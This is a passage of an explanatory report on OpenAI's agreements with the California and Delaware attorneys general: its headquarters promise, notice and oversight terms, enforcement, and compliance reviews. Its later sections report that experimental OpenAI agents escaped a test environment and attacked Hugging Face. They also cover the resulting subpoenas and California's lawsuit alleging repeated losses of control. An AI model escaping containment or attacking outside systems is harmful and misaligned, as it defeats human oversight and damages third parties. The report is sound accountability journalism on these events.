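The group cites no Delaware match for four of California's paragraphs, which cover the headquarters, the nonprofit's charitable assets in California, decisions that need the nonprofit's approval, and risks to teenagers. California's paragraphs 2 to 5 match Delaware's 1 to 4, and California's 8 matches Delaware's 6. Between those matches, Delaware has one paragraph (5) where California has two (6 and 7), on charitable assets and approvals. Delaware's paragraph 5 is more likely to be about approvals, since California's paragraph on assets is specifically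 about that state.

Delaware's list also has a paragraph 10, where California's promise about teenagers would fall. The two offices wrote to OpenAI together about children's safety in September, so both probably included the subject. The start of Delaware's list has no obvious place for a headquarters promise, though the paragraph on advance notice could still mention relocation.

The approvals stop the PBC from changing its rules to weaken the nonprofit. Under the California memorandum, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written consent to change its mission, sell the company or its main assets, or issue more Class N stock. It also needs consent to issue most new shares that carry a vote on directors, change its governance guidelines, or make other changes that would particularly harm the rights of Class N stock.

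The promise about teenagers is much weaker because it contains no specific measures or deadlines. OpenAI could probably satisfy it by continuing the safety work it had already announced.

The states may also have treated the price differently. California relied on OpenAI's own assurance, but Whitmer recalled on the podcast that Delaware's statement made Jennings's position depend on her own financial advisers finding the deal fair. If he remembered correctly, Delaware had the better safeguard, because its advisers did not work for OpenAI.

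### Must OpenAI stay in California?

Bonta announced that OpenAI "will remain right here in California", according to the California Department of Justice, but the commitment OpenAI signed is conditional. In paragraph 1 of the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit's headquarters in the state and to have the PBC's headquarters there too, subject to the nonprofit board's "ability to advance the mission" and both boards' fiduciary duties under Delaware law.

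That exception has at least two readings. On the narrow one, OpenAI could leave only if staying would prevent its directors from doing their duty. On the broader one, it could leave whenever they honestly believed another state would be better for the mission. The PBC's directors might also count lower taxes or costs in favor of a move, since choosing an office is not normally a safety decision and they could balance shareholders' interests against the mission. The memorandum does not settle which reading is right, and under the broader one the promise to stay in California would restrict OpenAI very little.

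Paragraph 19(d) of the memorandum supports the view that OpenAI may leave California in some circumstances. It requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to move either headquarters out of the state, which would make little sense if the memorandum ruled out every move. The notice period gives Bonta's office time to ask questions or prepare a legal challenge, but not the power to veto a move.

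The notice clause may also have a gap. It applies when the nonprofit consents to a move, but the memorandum does not list moving the headquarters among the PBC decisions that need the nonprofit's approval. OpenAI's other corporate documents may fill this gap. If they don't, the PBC could argue that it can relocate without the nonprofit's consent and so without triggering the notice. That argument would be risky because paragraph 1 would still apply and the nonprofit could replace the PBC's directors.

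The memorandum also doesn't define "headquarters" or set a minimum number of jobs or amount of office space. Its introduction describes OpenAI's plans to hire more people and expand its offices in the state, but gives no targets. OpenAI could therefore keep an official headquarters in San Francisco while growing mostly elsewhere.

Before the deal, OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move. On the day the deal closed, Altman wrote that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued". According to Obsolete, his statement contradicted the Journal's report.

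Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's leaders may have discussed leaving among themselves while Altman avoided making the threat to Bonta. But Bonta could have learned of those discussions from the news, and Mowshowitz suggested that a company as important as OpenAI might not need to make such a threat explicit. If the possibility of a move did affect the talks, OpenAI gained something by promising to stay when it had only discussed leaving. No published evidence shows that Bonta gave up any particular term in return.

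California's interest in the headquarters is mostly economic. According to the memorandum, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs in California and adds more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy. Bonta would probably keep his authority over the nonprofit if it moved its headquarters out of California but continued to operate there.

Delaware has more to lose legally than California if OpenAI reincorporates elsewhere. Governor Matt Meyer said he was proud that OpenAI would "continue to call Delaware home" (Delaware Governor's Office, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). Senator Chris Coons said the agreement reinforced the state's leading position in corporate governance (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

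Jennings's press release, however, does not include a promise to stay incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI must give her office advance notice of significant governance changes, which would presumably include reincorporating elsewhere. If the nonprofit reincorporated in another state, Delaware's attorney general would lose the main basis for overseeing it.

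## What can each state do if OpenAI breaks the terms, and what has it done?

Both attorneys general can demand information from OpenAI and take the company to court. But California's memorandum sets no penalty for breaking its terms, and Delaware's press release mentions none. Delaware had subpoenaed OpenAI by early November 2026, after the company's AI agents attacked another firm. California sued two weeks later under consumer protection and public nuisance laws, which it could have used without the memorandum.

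### How the two offices keep watch

The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI requires members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet Bonta's staff twice a year. Senior PBC executives must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission.

The nonprofit must also give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a charter amendment that weakens the Class N stock, or a headquarters move out of California. A notice that leaves out material facts doesn't count as filed, so it doesn't start the 21-day period. Bonta can hire outside experts to review the change and bill the nonprofit for reasonable costs. OpenAI must also send him the contract that gives the SSC its approval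 right and notify him before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

If a large investor agreed to buy control of the PBC, Bonta would have three weeks to hire bankers, question OpenAI and decide whether to ask a judge to stop the sale.

Delaware has nearly the same arrangements. Not For Private Gain matches California's paragraphs on meetings, notice and experts to paragraphs 16 to 18 of the Delaware statement. Its September 2026 review of OpenAI's compliance lists the notice of a headquarters move only for California (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

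The group is unsure whether this means more oversight than before. The nonprofit now controls less of the business, so charity law reaches less of it. But the attorneys general now have specific promises to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them. Previously, they had to decide to start an inquiry.

### What would follow a breach

Disputes over the California memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta could ask for an order making OpenAI comply. The memorandum contains no schedule of fines and no clause that would automatically undo the recapitalization. Ending the memorandum requires the written consent of both sides.

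The only parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit, although the PBC has to carry out many of the terms. A judge enforcing it would therefore probably address the order to the nonprofit, which could use its power over the PBC's board to make the PBC comply.

If Bonta found that OpenAI had given him false or incomplete information, he would have grounds to drop his promise not to object and challenge the recapitalization. Unwinding it would be very hard now, because OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, and a judge would hesitate to dismantle the structure the new investors had bought into. The threat of a challenge would probably be more useful in settlement talks than in court.

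Both attorneys general can also sue under charity law, with or without the agreements. Not For Private Gain argues that they could in principle act if the nonprofit's directors kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Jennings warned just after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

It is less clear that Jennings could enforce the Delaware statement as a contract, because it sets out her office's own position, whereas OpenAI signed California's memorandum. However, Not For Private Gain treats both documents as binding agreements, and OpenAI would have trouble denying commitments that Jennings made a condition of her decision.

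Neither state can directly enforce the other's document. The California memorandum applies only to its parties, and Delaware isn't one. Each state can rely on its own version of the shared terms, but Delaware has no version of OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Texas, Jennings could at most cite the broken promise as evidence that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duties.

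### Has OpenAI kept to the terms?

Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring, rated OpenAI on 20 commitments in its September review and did not identify a definite breach. It judged that OpenAI had met five, including nonprofit control of the PBC and the San Francisco headquarters. It presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, such as the regular meetings, mostly because it saw no public sign of a problem. It marked three as "potentially noncompliant" and the remaining four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

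One term not yet due required a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, a seat Paul Christiano then filled. The OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to the commitments made during both states' reviews, and he attends PBC board meetings as a nonvoting observer. California's text called for a "current" director and he was new to the board, but a court would be unlikely to give that difference much weight.

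The best public evidence that any of the terms has affected OpenAI's behavior is testimony from Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said its requests for more data had delayed other models and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

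The committee's resources look less satisfactory. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of them help the SSC oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description of the nonprofit is odd because its committee can halt the PBC's models.

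Under the memorandum, the PBC has to supply only what the nonprofit reasonably requires. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a stronger term, saying that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the SSC properly. If the nonprofit's board never asks for staff, the PBC may well have kept its promise, and an attorney general would have to argue that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their general duties.

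The dispute over independent directors has also grown. In September, Not For Private Gain counted six of the nine PBC directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the two bank chief executives who joined in July, whose banks are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Such a deal isn't necessarily improper, but both states required conflict-of-interest policies, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of its own.

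The two watchdogs seem to disagree about whether OpenAI has changed its mission. *OpenAI Report Card* complains that the company dropped "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain rates the promise to keep the mission unchanged as met. The memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so different wording elsewhere would not be a breach.

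OpenAI's first public report on its progress toward the mission was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the deal closed. OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and it is unclear whether the company met the date. The group wanted the report to explain what counts as a safety decision, which staff support the SSC, and how directors who sit on both boards handle their two roles. Under the memorandum, the report only has to "demonstrate" progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply with much less detail than the group wanted.

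Not For Private Gain also knew of no event that would have required 21 days' notice and no amendment to the PBC's charter. But OpenAI doesn't have to publish its notices, so the public might not learn of one unless an attorney general disclosed it.

### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI has taken the first step toward selling shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August 2026, its finance chief told employees the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

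A public listing would not end the California memorandum. It might not trigger the 21 days' notice either, because selling a minority of the shares to the public leaves the nonprofit's Class N stock, and so its control, in place. OpenAI would have to give notice if it rewrote the PBC's charter for the listing in a way that materially reduced the Class N rights. The PBC may also need the nonprofit's written consent to issue the new shares, depending on their voting rights, but that consent is not among the events the nonprofit must report to Bonta.

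Bonta can charge the nonprofit for experts only when they review a change that requires notice. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the listing, according to the Economic Security Project, one of the groups involved. If the listing doesn't require notice, California might have to pay for that valuation.

New shares would also shrink the nonprofit's stake. Not For Private Gain estimates that the March 2026 funding round may already have reduced it from 26% to about 22.3%. Removing a PBC director against the nonprofit's wishes would then need the votes of about 86% of the other shares, down from about 90%. A listing would probably lower that threshold further, though the yearly limit on removals and the nonprofit's right to choose replacements would still protect the nonprofit.

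Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing, and to publish any consent the nonprofit gives. Both attorneys general could reasonably ask for the same things at their regular meetings. Any gap in these protections would be far easier to fix before the public buys shares than afterward.

### The Hugging Face attack and the two subpoenas

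In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out about the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Bonta announced the subpoena on 1 October. A month later, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Jennings's office had also served a subpoena.

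A state doesn't need power over OpenAI's charity to do this. Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman about the attack on 3 August, and Alabama followed with its own subpoena, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Before the attack, 42 states were already investigating how OpenAI protected its users, their data and children, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

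California and Delaware can also ask whether the nonprofit's directors did their duty. For example, they could ask whether the SSC knew that agents had escaped before, and whether anyone weighed the drawbacks of stopping the tests against the mission. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The company restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, three days after the agents crashed an internal server.

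Those decisions look bad in hindsight, but they don't establish that OpenAI broke the rule on safety decisions, because it isn't publicly known whether the PBC's directors or the SSC took part in them or even heard about them. If nobody told the SSC, the more serious failing may be that its formal power to halt a model is of little use when staff don't report problems. OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

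The evidence that Jennings and Bonta coordinated in 2026 is thin. Their subpoenas concerned the same incident and became public about a month apart, but one would also expect this if the two offices had reacted separately to the same news. Nothing comparable to their joint letter of September 2025 is publicly known, but they may be sharing documents or dividing the work privately.

### California's lawsuit

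Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public, as he announced in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the PBC. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

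The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company answered California's subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the regular meetings under the memorandum had not given Bonta what he needed. The memorandum ties OpenAI's duty to provide timely information about its operations to those meetings, so it is debatable whether refusing to answer a subpoena would also breach the memorandum.

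The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which is specific to charities. The opening paragraphs describe OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" that put growth ahead of safety. Bonta could still bring the memorandum into the case by arguing that OpenAI also violated charity law, because the unfair competition law allows the state to treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice.

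Bonta had practical reasons to choose these laws. Under charity law, he might have had to prove what individual directors knew and that they put profit first. Under these laws, he can focus on what OpenAI told the public and how dangerous its testing was. He can also seek civil penalties, which the memorandum doesn't provide, and an order directly against the PBC, which isn't a party to the memorandum.

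California, unlike Delaware, can also use its AI safety law, SB 53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. The title page doesn't cite that law, possibly because the Hugging Face attack came from models still in testing. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework OpenAI published to comply with SB 53 mostly covers models released to outside users.

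Suing the nonprofit would be slightly awkward for Bonta because his office must also protect its charitable assets, and any penalty the nonprofit paid would leave less money for its mission. He could instead seek the money from the PBC and ask the nonprofit only for changes in oversight, though the nonprofit would still bear part of the cost through its shares in the PBC.

Before the lawsuit, OpenAI presented itself as cooperative. In August a spokesperson called the attack "an important moment for AI safety" and promised the authorities and the public a technical report, which OpenAI published later that month. The company also asked California to strengthen SB 53, including by adding independent audits. In his complaint, Bonta calls OpenAI's public statements about the attack "self-serving".

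The memorandum does little to help OpenAI defend the case, because both sides reserved their rights in any other litigation. For the same reason, the lawsuit doesn't stop the attorney general from using his other powers. He could still go to court over the memorandum or the directors' duties, and evidence from this case about who at OpenAI knew of the escapes would help him do so.
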